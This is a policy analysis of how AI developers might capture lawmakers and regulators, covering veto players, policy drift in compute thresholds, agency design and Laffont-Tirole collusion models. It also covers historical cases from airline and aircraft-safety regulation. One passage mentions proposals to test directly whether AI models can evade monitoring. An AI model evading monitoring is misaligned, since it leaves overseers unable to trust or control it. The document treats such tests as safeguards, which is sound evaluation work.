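Gehlbach and Malesky (2007) reached a related conclusion earlier, with a different argument, in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*. They point out that the winset shows only which policies could pass, and that the policy that does pass depends on who writes the proposal. On the scale of strictness, a president who could legislate alone would choose 10. If the House gained both a veto and the right to write the bill, it could propose 20, the strictest rule the president would accept. The extra veto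 player would then make the rule stricter without enlarging the winset.

In data from 24 postcommunist countries, having more veto players was associated with larger policy changes while the economy was still largely unreformed, and with smaller changes once the initial reforms were complete. The 2007 argument applies only if the veto players agree on the direction of change and the new player controls the agenda. An AI bill could meet both conditions if, for example, a committee that favoured strict rules wrote the bill and every other player wanted some rule.

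### When checks make politicians cheaper to influence

The cost example treats each player's price as fixed. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) argue in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* that checks can lower that price. They wanted to explain why voters sometimes remove limits on presidential power that are supposed to protect them.

In their model, a poor majority elects a president who sets taxes and can spend the revenue on transfers to voters or keep it as personal "rents". The president values both. A rich elite wants less redistribution, and with probability q it is organised well enough to offer the president a bribe.

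Without checks, the president takes an amount R in rents and gives the rest of the revenue to the poor. This is the president's favourite outcome, so no bribe worth paying would let the elite change it. With checks, a legislator can redirect the rents, so the president ends up with none. If the elite is unorganised, the poor then receive all the revenue. But a president without rents values even a small bribe, so an organised elite can cheaply buy lower transfers.

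If the president cares enough about money, the organised elite takes the entire revenue, T. The majority therefore loses R for certain without checks and loses T with probability q under them, so it does better without checks when q × T is greater than R. For example, if an unchecked president would keep a fifth of the revenue, voters should prefer to remove the checks once the chance of an organised elite exceeds one in five.

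Acemoglu and colleagues apply the theory to three Latin American constitutions that strengthened the president. Voters approved them with 72% of the vote in Venezuela in 1999, 64% in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009. Supporters complained that an oligarchy controlled politics through the legislature and the separation of powers. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that the presidents never explicitly said in their speeches that checks make a president cheap to buy. The cases are good evidence that voters feared elite control, but weaker evidence for the mechanism in the model.

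The theory is about "weakly institutionalized" countries, where bribery and other influence outside elections are a major concern. The United States has stronger courts and laws against bribery, although influence in the model also includes lobbying. The theory also requires that checks deprive politicians of something they value. But an American committee chair may gain attention and bargaining power from holding a veto, which could make the chair more expensive to win over.

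Suppose prices did fall, and adding a fourth veto player, who costs 15, halved the cost of the other three to 5, 10 and 20. The developer could then block a bill for 5 instead of 10 and enact one for 50 instead of 70, so the extra veto would make both kinds of capture cheaper. In an online appendix, Acemoglu and colleagues obtain similar results from a version of their model with veto players, so the problem does not depend on the model having a president and a legislator.

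### How an unchanged rule can weaken

Even a strict rule that is too politically risky to repeal may stop working. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker define policy drift as a change in a policy's outcomes caused by failing to update it as circumstances change. They describe drift as increasingly common amid polarization and gridlock. The federal minimum wage, for example, rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009, but Congress didn't link it to prices, so inflation then reduced its value without a vote.

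Drift undermines the protection that veto points give a strict rule. In the cost example, the developer had to spend 70 to repeal the rule. If the rule needs regular updates to stay effective, the developer can instead leave it in place and block each update for 10.

Drift counts as capture only if industry deliberately caused it, so an outdated rule that legislators neglected would not qualify. This distinction is hard to apply. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) note in *Reassessing Policy Drift* that drift is hard to study because inaction is difficult to observe. To show capture, an investigator would need to find a proposed update and establish that industry stopped it.

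A fixed threshold for training computation is especially prone to drift. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

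The line assumes that the most capable models use the most computation, which was already doubtful in 2025. GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, attributes much of the recent progress mainly to better algorithms.

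Suppose developers halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only a tenth of that in a little over three years. By then, a company could release an equally dangerous model that the unchanged law would not cover.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. As computation gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross the threshold, including those whose models are far behind the leading ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to deal with many models or raise the threshold over time.

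Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the rule. It has to fall as algorithms improve if the rule is meant to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but rise as computation gets cheaper if the rule is meant to burden only the few leading developers. This is part of the disagreement between Anthropic and David Sacks. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his objection that this was about a hundredth of the computation behind leading models and would impose costs that small firms could not easily absorb. He had earlier warned that a draft bill with that threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond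 Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

McCandlish said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently. If so, the threshold would be a poor entry barrier for Anthropic to seek, though only the companies know how much computation each uses. A revenue test like California's would also spare most small firms. So far, the drift of the 10^26 threshold looks more like obsolescence than capture. It would start to look like capture if developers who benefit from the threshold lobbied successfully to keep it.

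A general duty to test models that pose "severe" risks would drift less, because officials could apply it to new kinds of model without an amendment. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) pairs drift with "conversion", in which people change a policy's effects by putting its existing rules to a different use. A developer that cannot get the statute amended may instead try to influence the officials who decide what "severe" means.

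Some scholars doubt that having many veto players necessarily makes policy slow to adapt. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* challenges the usual view that a country has to choose between stable policies and adaptable ones. Politicians who expect to work together for years can support a policy update now in return for a concession later, which allows some countries to have both. Such bargains need trust and a reasonable chance that the other side will still be in office to keep its word, and polarized politics makes both less likely.

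### Changing what happens without agreement

Legislators can reduce these problems in advance by writing into a law what will happen if they later fail to agree. For example, a sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a review, but it also changes the status quo to "no rule" on that date. Repealing a strict testing law before it expires would cost the developer 70, while preventing its renewal would cost 10. The developer could also offer not to block renewal in return for an exemption.

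Sunsets are therefore risky for rules that protect the public and more useful for concessions to industry. Suppose a federal law suspends state AI laws for five years. To renew the suspension, developers would have to win over every veto player, while defenders of the state laws would need only one. Permanent preemption reverses those positions. Discussing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, thezvi objected in *AI #179 Part 2* that states would permanently lose their powers even if the federal official in charge chose not to enforce the law. A sunset on the preemption would give Congress a reason to check whether the official had enforced the law. A sunset could also suit a rule that critics suspect of keeping out rivals, since the firms that benefit would have to justify it again at each renewal.

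A mandatory deadline requires an agency to write or update a rule by a certain date. A deadline alone does little to change the default policy, because the old one usually stays in force if the agency is late. Someone may have to sue to enforce the deadline, and a court that orders the agency to act will often let it decide what the rule says. In the meantime, a developer can keep benefiting from the delay.

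A deadline has more force if a strict rule takes effect when the agency misses it. In its 1984 hazardous waste amendments, Congress banned land disposal of any listed waste for which the Environmental Protection Agency had not set a treatment standard by May 1990. An AI law could similarly forbid the release of models above a certain capability until an agency had issued testing standards. Developers would then want the agency to finish on time. They would also have a strong reason to lobby it for lenient standards, and winning over one agency might be easier than winning over three veto players.

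Automatic triggers go further, because they change a rule without a new decision. A law could lower its computation threshold by a formula as algorithms improve, or impose extra duties on any model that scored above a set level on a capability test. To stop the change, a developer would have to get the law amended, so the cost of weakening it would return to 70.

It is hard to find a measure that tracks the danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats computation as a first filter to identify models for closer evaluation, and recommends that regulators update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures. The problem became clearer in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common speed limit for the industry based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. A lower loss means better prediction.

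Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with figures showing that this measure could misrank models' capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a pretraining loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149 because of later reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, or respond to a limit on pretraining by relying more on reinforcement learning.

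Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, evidence on how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. His company, like Pachocki's, would be subject to any such rule, so legislators have reason to check both proposals with people who do not work for a developer. A combination of measures is harder to game than a single number, but it is less automatic because someone has to choose the tests, replace them when models outgrow them, and decide what to do when the results conflict.

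## Why might an expert agency resist capture, and why might it fail?

Someone has to keep replacing the tests in a rule for frontier models, and an agency could do so without a new vote in Congress. Whether it would choose good tests depends on what its staff know, whom they listen to and what they stand to gain.

### The case for delegation

Supporters of agencies have long defended them on the grounds of expertise. James Landis, who helped design the American regulatory agencies of the 1930s, wrote that as regulation grew, "the need for expertness became dominant". Expertise protects against capture because it lets officials check what a firm tells them. If a developer tells a Senate committee that a test for biological-weapons risk is unworkable, the senators may have no way to judge, but an official who has run the test on three other models can disagree. Agency staff can also follow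 the same developers year after year, while a senator may look at AI only when Congress is considering a bill.

An agency may even help by standing between firms and politicians. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai 2025) models an agency that stops politicians from receiving or acting on information they would otherwise use, whereas the usual argument is that agencies obtain information politicians cannot get. The information comes from an outsider, such as the regulated firm, which decides how good to make it. An official whose policy preferences make them harder to satisfy can get better evidence from the firm than the politician could. Delegation can then limit capture aimed at elected leaders. In case studies by Tai (2019), agencies that started from rules further from industry's wishes likewise drew more information from it.

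Agencies can also revise their rules faster than Congress can. A developer could no longer let a strict rule become outdated by blocking each update at a veto point, though it could try to win over the agency instead. Dickinson objects that rulemaking has become so laborious that agencies avoid it, which limits this advantage. The advantage would be greatest if the statute let the agency change technical details, such as the list of tests, by a shorter procedure. The agency could also use its speed to loosen rules.

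Finally, an agency that relaxes a rule must publish its reasoning, whereas a committee chair can let a bill die without giving a reason. A court can strike down the agency's change if the reasoning is poor. In 1981 the federal road safety agency cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately justified the decision.

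Judicial review works less well against an agency that does little, because courts seldom second-guess a decision not to inspect a firm or seek a penalty. It also has drawbacks, since every extra procedural step gives a well-funded firm another chance to object or sue. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, liberal lawyers in the 1960s and 1970s came to believe that only intensive review would stop powerful groups from winning special favours. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley accepts that procedure can discourage capture but thinks it does so less directly than its supporters assume.

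### Protection beyond dismissal

The law professor Rachel Barkow looked at how to design agencies that face pressure mostly from one side. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, gives four reasons why agencies tend to favour the industries they regulate:

- Firms can afford to watch every decision and challenge those they dislike, so an agency that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to cooperate.
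- Firms lobby and donate to the legislators who control the agency's budget. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001, described constant threats of budget cuts if it pursued aggressive rules.
- Officials may hope to work in the industry later.
- Firms hold much of the information that the agency needs.

Lawyers usually call an American agency independent if the president can dismiss its leaders only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. Such agencies also tend to have several commissioners instead of one head and to be exempt from White House review of their rules. Barkow considers the preoccupation with dismissal odd, because limits on dismissal protect an agency from the president, but a firm can apply the same pressure through Congress or another agency.

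She therefore adds five "equalizing factors": the agency's source of funding, the rules on who can lead it and what jobs they can take afterwards, its relationships with other federal agencies, its relationships with state officials, and its political tools. Other agencies and state officials can either support the agency or get in its way. Its political tools are publishing information that attracts public attention, recruiting powerful allies, and including advocates for the public in its own structure. *Designing Agency Independence* (Metzger, 2011) also picks out an agency's control over its own testimony and litigation. An AI agency with these tools could publish a worrying test result even if legislators friendly to the developer did not want it to.

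The Consumer Product Safety Commission shows how hard it is to judge whether independence works. In a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss commissioners, the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from 40 National, State, and Local Consumer, Privacy and Open Markets Groups praised the commission for stable, expert enforcement. It contrasted independent commissions with the aviation and meat-inspection regulators, which sit inside government departments and, in the groups' view, gave in to industry. But Barkow cites the same commission as "vivid proof" that the traditional features of independence are not enough. The groups chose examples to support their case, so their comparison can't separate the effect of independence from other differences between the agencies.

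Agency leaders are now losing their protection from dismissal. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* suggests that Congress could partly make up for this with clearer statutes, stricter transparency requirements and rules that nobody may change for a fixed period. All three limit what those leaders can concede under pressure.

Barkow's advice may not fully fit frontier AI. She says that other designs may suit an industry with powerful interests on both sides, as AI had in the 2026 midterms. But the side that favoured stricter rules relied heavily on Anthropic's money, so the public would be unwise to count on that side when Anthropic's interests differ from the public's. Bagley (2010) argues in *Agency Hygiene* that Barkow's proposals largely leave open what to do about an agency that industry has already captured. Congress could redesign such an agency but might take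 a very long time, which makes the initial design of an AI agency especially important.

### How a legislature can prevent collusion

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out formally how the threat of capture should affect an agency's powers. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, treat regulation as a relationship between a legislature, an agency and a firm. The version in Laffont and Tirole (1988) works as follows:

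1. The firm knows whether its technology is efficient, and the legislature does not. An efficient firm can pretend to be inefficient, put less effort into cutting costs and keep the benefit, which economists call a "rent".
2. The agency investigates. It has a fixed chance of finding proof of the firm's technology, and otherwise finds nothing. It can hide the proof but cannot forge it.
3. The legislature announces how it will reward the agency and pay the firm after each possible report.
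4. The firm can offer the agency something for hiding the proof. This might be cash, but more often it is a future job, friendly treatment or freedom from public criticism.
5. The agency reports what it found, or says that it found nothing, and the legislature carries out its announced plan.

An inefficient firm has nothing to gain from concealment, because it earns no rent either way. An efficient firm loses its rent if the proof comes out. Call the firm's gain from concealment *G*, and the extra reward the agency receives for reporting the proof *r*. Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, since they carry legal risk and officials may value them less than they cost. Let *k* be what the firm must spend to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit. The agency will report honestly if

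*k* × *r* ≥ *G*.

In other words, compensating the agency for its lost reward must cost the firm at least as much as the firm would gain.

The legislature can satisfy this condition by raising the reward or by reducing the firm's gain. Rewards come from taxes, which have costs of their own, so in Laffont and Tirole's model the legislature does some of both. When the agency has found no proof, the legislature asks firms for less cost-cutting effort, which brings their contracts closer to simple reimbursement. This makes regulation less efficient but reduces what a firm gains by suppressing evidence.

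The legislature in this model prevents every bribe, so an investigator would find no corruption. The risk of capture would still do harm, because it would lead to blunter rules than an incorruptible agency would need. Laffont and Tirole say actual collusion is likely to be only the tip of the iceberg.

### A suppressed test result

The same reasoning applies if an agency tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Suppose one model in five has such a capability, and the agency's test always detects it. Full safeguards would cost the developer $100 million and remove the danger. Without them, a dangerous model does $600 million of harm on average.

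At first, the agency's report alone determines what the statute requires of the developer. The developer must install full safeguards if the agency reports the capability, but can release the model immediately if the agency reports nothing. Suppressing a bad result is therefore worth $100 million to the developer.

Suppose hiding the capability is worth $100 million to the developer, which has to spend $4 to give officials a benefit they value at $1. It can then offer them at most $25 million of benefit. To keep the agency honest, the legislature must make it $25 million better off for reporting the capability, perhaps through its budget or its staff's promotions. If the legislature can manage only $10 million, the developer can outbid it, and the result stays hidden.

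The legislature could instead require basic safeguards costing $60 million for every model, whatever the test finds. The agency would decide only whether the developer must add the remaining $40 million of safeguards. Suppressing the test result would then be worth $40 million to the developer, so it could offer officials at most $10 million of benefit. The legislature can match that, so the condition holds.

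| Rule | Developer's gain from suppression | Reward needed | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency decides everything and reports honestly | $100m | $25m | $20m |
| Agency decides everything but suppresses bad results | $100m | Not paid | $120m |
| Basic safeguards for all, agency decides on the rest | $40m | $10m | $68m |
| Full safeguards for all | $0 | $0 | $100m |

The last column adds the cost of safeguards to the harm from dangerous models, leaving out rewards and favours. For basic safeguards, the total is 60 + (1/5 × 40) = $68 million. An honest agency with full discretion would be by far the cheapest arrangement, at $20 million. But a $10 million reward is not enough to keep such an agency honest, so the legislature does better to limit the agency's discretion and accept unnecessary safeguards on the four in five models that are harmless. The threat of capture therefore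 adds $48 million to the total.

Other reforms could make the full-discretion rule safe. If a ban on industry jobs raised the cost of delivering $1 of benefit from $4 to $10, the $10 million reward would be enough, because matching it would cost $100 million. Limits on discretion are therefore partly a substitute for other safeguards.

The outcome also depends on what happens when the agency reports nothing. If the law forbade release until the agency had reported evidence of safety, the developer would gain nothing from the agency hiding a bad result, since the model would stay off the market either way. A rival might then want the agency to hide a good one. The protection against the developer's influence depends on the agency being unable to forge evidence. In practice, judging whether a model is safe is often subjective, and a friendly agency could accept a weak case. Laffont and Tirole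 also treat the agency's chance of finding proof as fixed, whereas a real agency could run an easy test and have nothing to hide.

Limiting an agency's discretion also relies on the legislature to write better rules than the agency would. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, and admit that this is clearly an oversimplification. If a developer can influence the committee that drafts the statute more easily than it can influence the agency's staff, a detailed statute could make capture worse.

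Rival lobbies do not always cancel each other out. In one version of the model, a firm's production causes pollution that local environmentalists want to reduce. The firm does not want the legislature to learn that its technology is efficient, because it would lose its rent. The environmentalists also benefit from the legislature's ignorance, because an uninformed legislature orders less production. When the environmentalists organise better, the firm's rent rises. They have no such power if the question is how much pollution the firm can afford to clean up, because they then need the legislature to learn the truth. A safety group that wants test results published is in that weaker position.

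### Capture without a bribe

An agency may favour industry even if nobody offers its staff anything. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how firms can gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. American agencies must consider all the comments they receive, however long, whereas appeal courts limit the length of written arguments.

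As the file grows, groups with little money stop taking part because they can't afford to read it. The agency then hears only from the remaining participants, who can threaten to sue if it ignores a point. Overstretched staff may welcome a rule drafted by industry because it's the fastest way to finish. Wagner says this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when the firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it would exclude cases where firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone, although the public might be no better off.

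Tran and colleagues found little sign that businesses overwhelmed agencies with sources when they commented on AI. But Wagner also counts secrecy as an information cost, and this part of her argument fits frontier AI better. A regulator that receives a two-page summary of an internal safety test may be more dependent on the developer than one that receives 2,000 pages of data.

Officials may also come to share the industry's worldview, which James Kwak calls cultural capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) applies the idea to American bank regulators before 2008. In 2003, one regulator proposed exempting national banks from many state laws. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the regulator kept the main policy with some changes. Kwak doubts that material self-interest fully explains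 such decisions, because regulators seem to have believed that deregulation was good for the public.

According to ProMarket's summary, he suggests that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. An AI official who trained in the same university department as a developer's safety staff, admires their research and meets them at conferences would be open to influence in all three ways.

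Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak acknowledges that many of the banking policies were defensible at the time and that a bad outcome does not show that a decision was bad. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he concedes that cultural capture is hard to identify in data, since nobody records, for example, how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the idea with the classic account of capture, in which some groups win because they have more at stake and can organise more easily. Evidence on stakes and organisation is much easier to collect than evidence on how an official came to hold a belief.

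Capture may also grow with time. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory commissions often begin vigorously and then become closely identified with the industry and dependent on it. Olney had predicted this for the railway commission in 1892. David Martimort modeled the process formally in "The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies" (1999). Courts won't enforce a secret bargain between an agency and a firm, so each must trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings make that easier, so collusion becomes a greater danger as the agency ages. In the model, the legislature's best response is to reduce the agency's discretion over time by binding it with more rules.

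A similar need for trust may explain why the revolving door is so useful to firms. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (DeChiara and Schwarz, 2023), a firm may prefer to reward lenient regulators with jobs instead of hidden payments, because the jobs are public and show current officials that the firm keeps its promises.

Martimort's remedy of making an agency more rule-bound each year would also make it slower to adapt to changes in AI, and fast adaptation was one of the main reasons to create it. A legislature could instead have the agency rotate staff between the developers they oversee, so that the same people do not deal with each other for years, though staff would lose some of their detailed knowledge.

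### How politics shapes an agency at birth

Real legislators have aims other than serving the public, the only aim considered so far. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in "Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control" (1987) that legislators use procedure to keep agencies loyal to the coalition that created them. *Regulatory Pluralism* notes that political scientists and legal scholars have largely accepted the theory.

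Legislators cannot follow every decision, and punishing an agency afterwards is difficult, partly because the coalition that passed the original law may no longer be able to get a new one past every veto player. They therefore set the agency's procedures in advance. Requiring it to announce proposals and take comments gives affected groups time to complain to their allies in Congress. Legislators can also "stack the deck" by choosing who may take part, what evidence the agency must consider and who carries the burden of proof. An AI statute that required the agency to prove a model dangerous would favour developers for decades, even if every later official wanted strict rules.

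These alarms may serve industry better than the public, because firms can afford to keep watch. Deck-stacking could equally protect the public if the coalition that passed the law wanted it to. The theory predicts that an agency will tend to serve whoever was influential when Congress wrote its statute, so a law that developers helped to draft could build in their advantages.

Terry Moe was more pessimistic. In "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) he pointed out that an agency's opponents usually help to design it, because its supporters need their votes. Opponents want an agency that cannot do its job, so they ask for divided authority, slow procedures and many opportunities to appeal. Supporters may add restrictions too, because their opponents could one day run the agency and use any freedom it has to undo their policies.

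Barkow observes that the statute of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of Moe's examples, contained procedures meant to help consumers that ended up benefiting industry. Moe's argument also implies that veto points can weaken the agencies proposed as an alternative to them, because each player whose consent a bill requires can demand a weakness in the new agency in return for its consent. A critic might later cite the agency's poor record as evidence against delegation, when that record resulted from the bargain that created the agency.

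Party control affects these bargains. In David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999), Congress can either write the details of a law itself, which takes time and bargaining in committees that may not know enough, or delegate them and risk an agency that wants something different. Epstein and O'Halloran tested this account on 257 major laws from 1947 to 1992 and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion under divided government. They also found that, among agencies created between 1947 and 1990, Congress chose independent ones more often when the president belonged to the other party.

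David Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) used data on agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that divided government made Congress more likely to insulate new agencies from the president. In later work, Lewis found that insulated agencies lasted longer. He and William Howell showed that presidents had created more than half of the postwar agencies without a statute, and that these agencies tended to be less insulated.

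A frontier AI regulator created under divided government would probably have narrower powers but more independence from the president. Under one-party control, Congress would be more likely to give broad powers to an agency that the president directs. Neither design is clearly better at resisting capture. Narrow powers reduce what a developer can gain from the agency, but they can also leave it unable to address some dangers.

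These studies explain why politicians insulate agencies but do not measure how well insulated agencies resist industry. Lewis notes that an agency shielded from the president but not from Congress will tend to follow Congress. If developers have more allies on the oversight committees than in the White House, shielding the agency only from the president would help them.

### When a few firms hold the expertise

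The concentration of AI expertise among developers strengthens the case for a specialist agency, but only if the agency can acquire its own knowledge. Legislators would depend on developers at least as much as an agency would, so leaving decisions to Congress would not reduce that dependence. But an agency that lacked the staff, computing power or access to test models itself would rely mostly on developers' reports. It could give AI more attention than Congress does, and perhaps have the bargaining advantage in Tai's model, but it would have little independent knowledge.

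The revolving door can make capture cheaper. A developer may need a former official's skills, so promising a job costs it much less than a bribe worth the same to the official. In the worked example, if the developer's cost of delivering $1 of benefit fell from $4 to $2, a $10 million reward could protect the agency only against a gain from suppression of up to $20 million. The statute would then have to require $80 million of safeguards for every model, and the average cost would rise from $68 million to $84 million.

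Cultural capture and Martimort's ageing problem also become more serious. The agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of researchers as the developers, and its staff would deal with the same few firms on model after model. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had already noticed officials deferring to prominent figures in the industry. Splitting the work between several regulators would give developers more people to win over, but it would also leave each regulator with fewer of the scarce experts.

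Secrecy also weakens the public groups that Wagner hopes will test industry's claims, because they cannot do so without the companies' evidence. Requiring companies to disclose raw test results to the agency would therefore help more than another round of public comments, provided that the agency could repeat some of the tests.

Rivalry between developers gives an agency some protection against capture. Wagner proposes setting the dominant participants against each other so that they expose weaknesses in one another's claims, and the leading AI companies have the expertise and motive to do this. A developer that had paid for an expensive safeguard would have good reason to tell the agency that a competitor's cheaper one did not work. But it would have no such reason to challenge a lenient standard that saved every developer money.

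## How have expert agencies fared in airlines, drugs and nuclear power?

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) enforced rules that suited all the large American airlines, so no airline had much reason to object when the board was lenient with its rivals. The CAB became the textbook example of a captured agency. Its own leaders later helped to abolish it, which theories of capture had not predicted. The agencies that regulate aircraft safety, drugs and nuclear reactors have had more mixed records.

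### Airline prices

The CAB was an independent commission of five members, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. It decided which airlines could fly each route and what fares they could charge. It reserved the busiest routes for established "trunk" carriers because it assumed that competing airlines, like competing railways, would have to duplicate expensive facilities. Bailey argues in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that this assumption was mistaken, because the fixed facilities in air travel are airports and air traffic systems, which governments control.

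The CAB was still keeping out new trunk carriers in 1976, five years after Stigler remarked on the practice. Elizabeth Bailey, who sat on the board in its last years, writes that it rejected scores of applications over the years. In the early 1970s it refused to consider any applications for new routes. Robson, in *Airline Deregulation*, recalls that even Continental, an established airline, needed eight years to get permission to fly between San Diego and Denver.

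A review of *Deregulating the Airlines* (Bailey, Graham and Kaplan, 1985) calls the airlines the principal lobbyists for the CAB's creation. But they gained less from its protection than one might expect, because much of what passengers overpaid went on flying empty seats. The CAB fixed fares without limiting the number of flights, so airlines competed by adding more, and their planes flew little more than half full.

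The best evidence of harm came from airlines that the CAB did not regulate because they operated within a single state. In 1974 Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $18.75 to fly the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles. CAB-regulated airlines charged $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington, a route with similar traffic. Pacific Southwest put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60% of them, or about 95 passengers per flight. American Airlines put 121 seats in the same model and filled 55%, or about 67 passengers. The airlines' trade association could explain only about $6 of the fare gap, which was $20 or $30 on most routes.

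This case meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture better than most. The comparison with California provides an account of the public interest that evidence could have disproved, and the lobbying shows intent. A sceptic could reply that the board honestly believed in the railway analogy, but that is harder to accept after 1962, when the economist Richard Caves found no evidence that airlines became cheaper to run as they grew, and so no need for federal control of entry.

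Most of the big airlines and their unions opposed deregulation, and one ally with a veto should have been enough for them to stop it. In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) ask why a diffuse public interest beat them, and why the regulatory commissions led the change instead of obstructing it. According to McDonnell's summary of their account in *What caused airline deregulation*, politicians used public hearings to take captured regulators to task, economists supplied the analysis, and presidents appointed reformers to run the agencies.

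Senator Edward Kennedy held the most important hearings in 1975. They publicised the California fares and answered the airlines' objections one at a time. John Robson, who became the CAB's chairman that year, took up deregulation partly for personal satisfaction. In an interview quoted by the Hoover Institution, he said that "you don't get a chance to change things very significantly very often". In 1976 the board under Robson asked Congress to deregulate air cargo, which it did in November 1977 with the cargo airlines' support. The reform's quick success made a passenger bill easier to pass.

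Alfred Kahn, an economist who became chairman in 1977, acted without waiting for that bill. His board allowed more discount fares and moved to open underserved airports to any airline. These decisions changed the status quo that airlines could preserve by blocking reform. In 1975 they would have kept their protected routes, but by 1978 the board was already opening those routes. The CAB had used its wide discretion to benefit the established airlines for decades, and the same discretion allowed new leaders to act against them without a vote in Congress.

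The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out controls on routes and fares, and the board closed at the start of 1985. Congress kept subsidies for flights to small communities, which had feared losing their service. Bailey cites an estimate that fares in 2005 were about 30% lower than the old formula would have set, saving passengers about $28 billion that year.

### Aircraft safety

The 1978 Act left safety with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sits inside the Department of Transportation under a single administrator. Congress originally told the FAA to promote aviation as well as keep it safe, but dropped promotion from the agency's main duties in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

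The FAA has to certify the design of every new airliner and then each finished aircraft, but it does not have the staff to do all this itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400, against at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA therefore delegates much of the work to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf. In principle, they handle routine matters so that FAA staff can examine new or safety-critical designs.

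The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model, and it wanted to spare its customers the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The MAX had larger engines that affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically on a reading from a single sensor. The committee traced how warnings about this system failed to reach the FAA:

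- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Four authorized representatives knew about the test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might attract closer scrutiny and more training. A representative agreed to the plan.
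- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA.
- In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

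The report, by the committee's Democratic staff, attributes the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture". Some of its evidence points to deception instead, because officials could not have been won over to a redesign they had never heard of. The representatives' silence was not always against the rules, because the FAA had not required them to report everything they knew.

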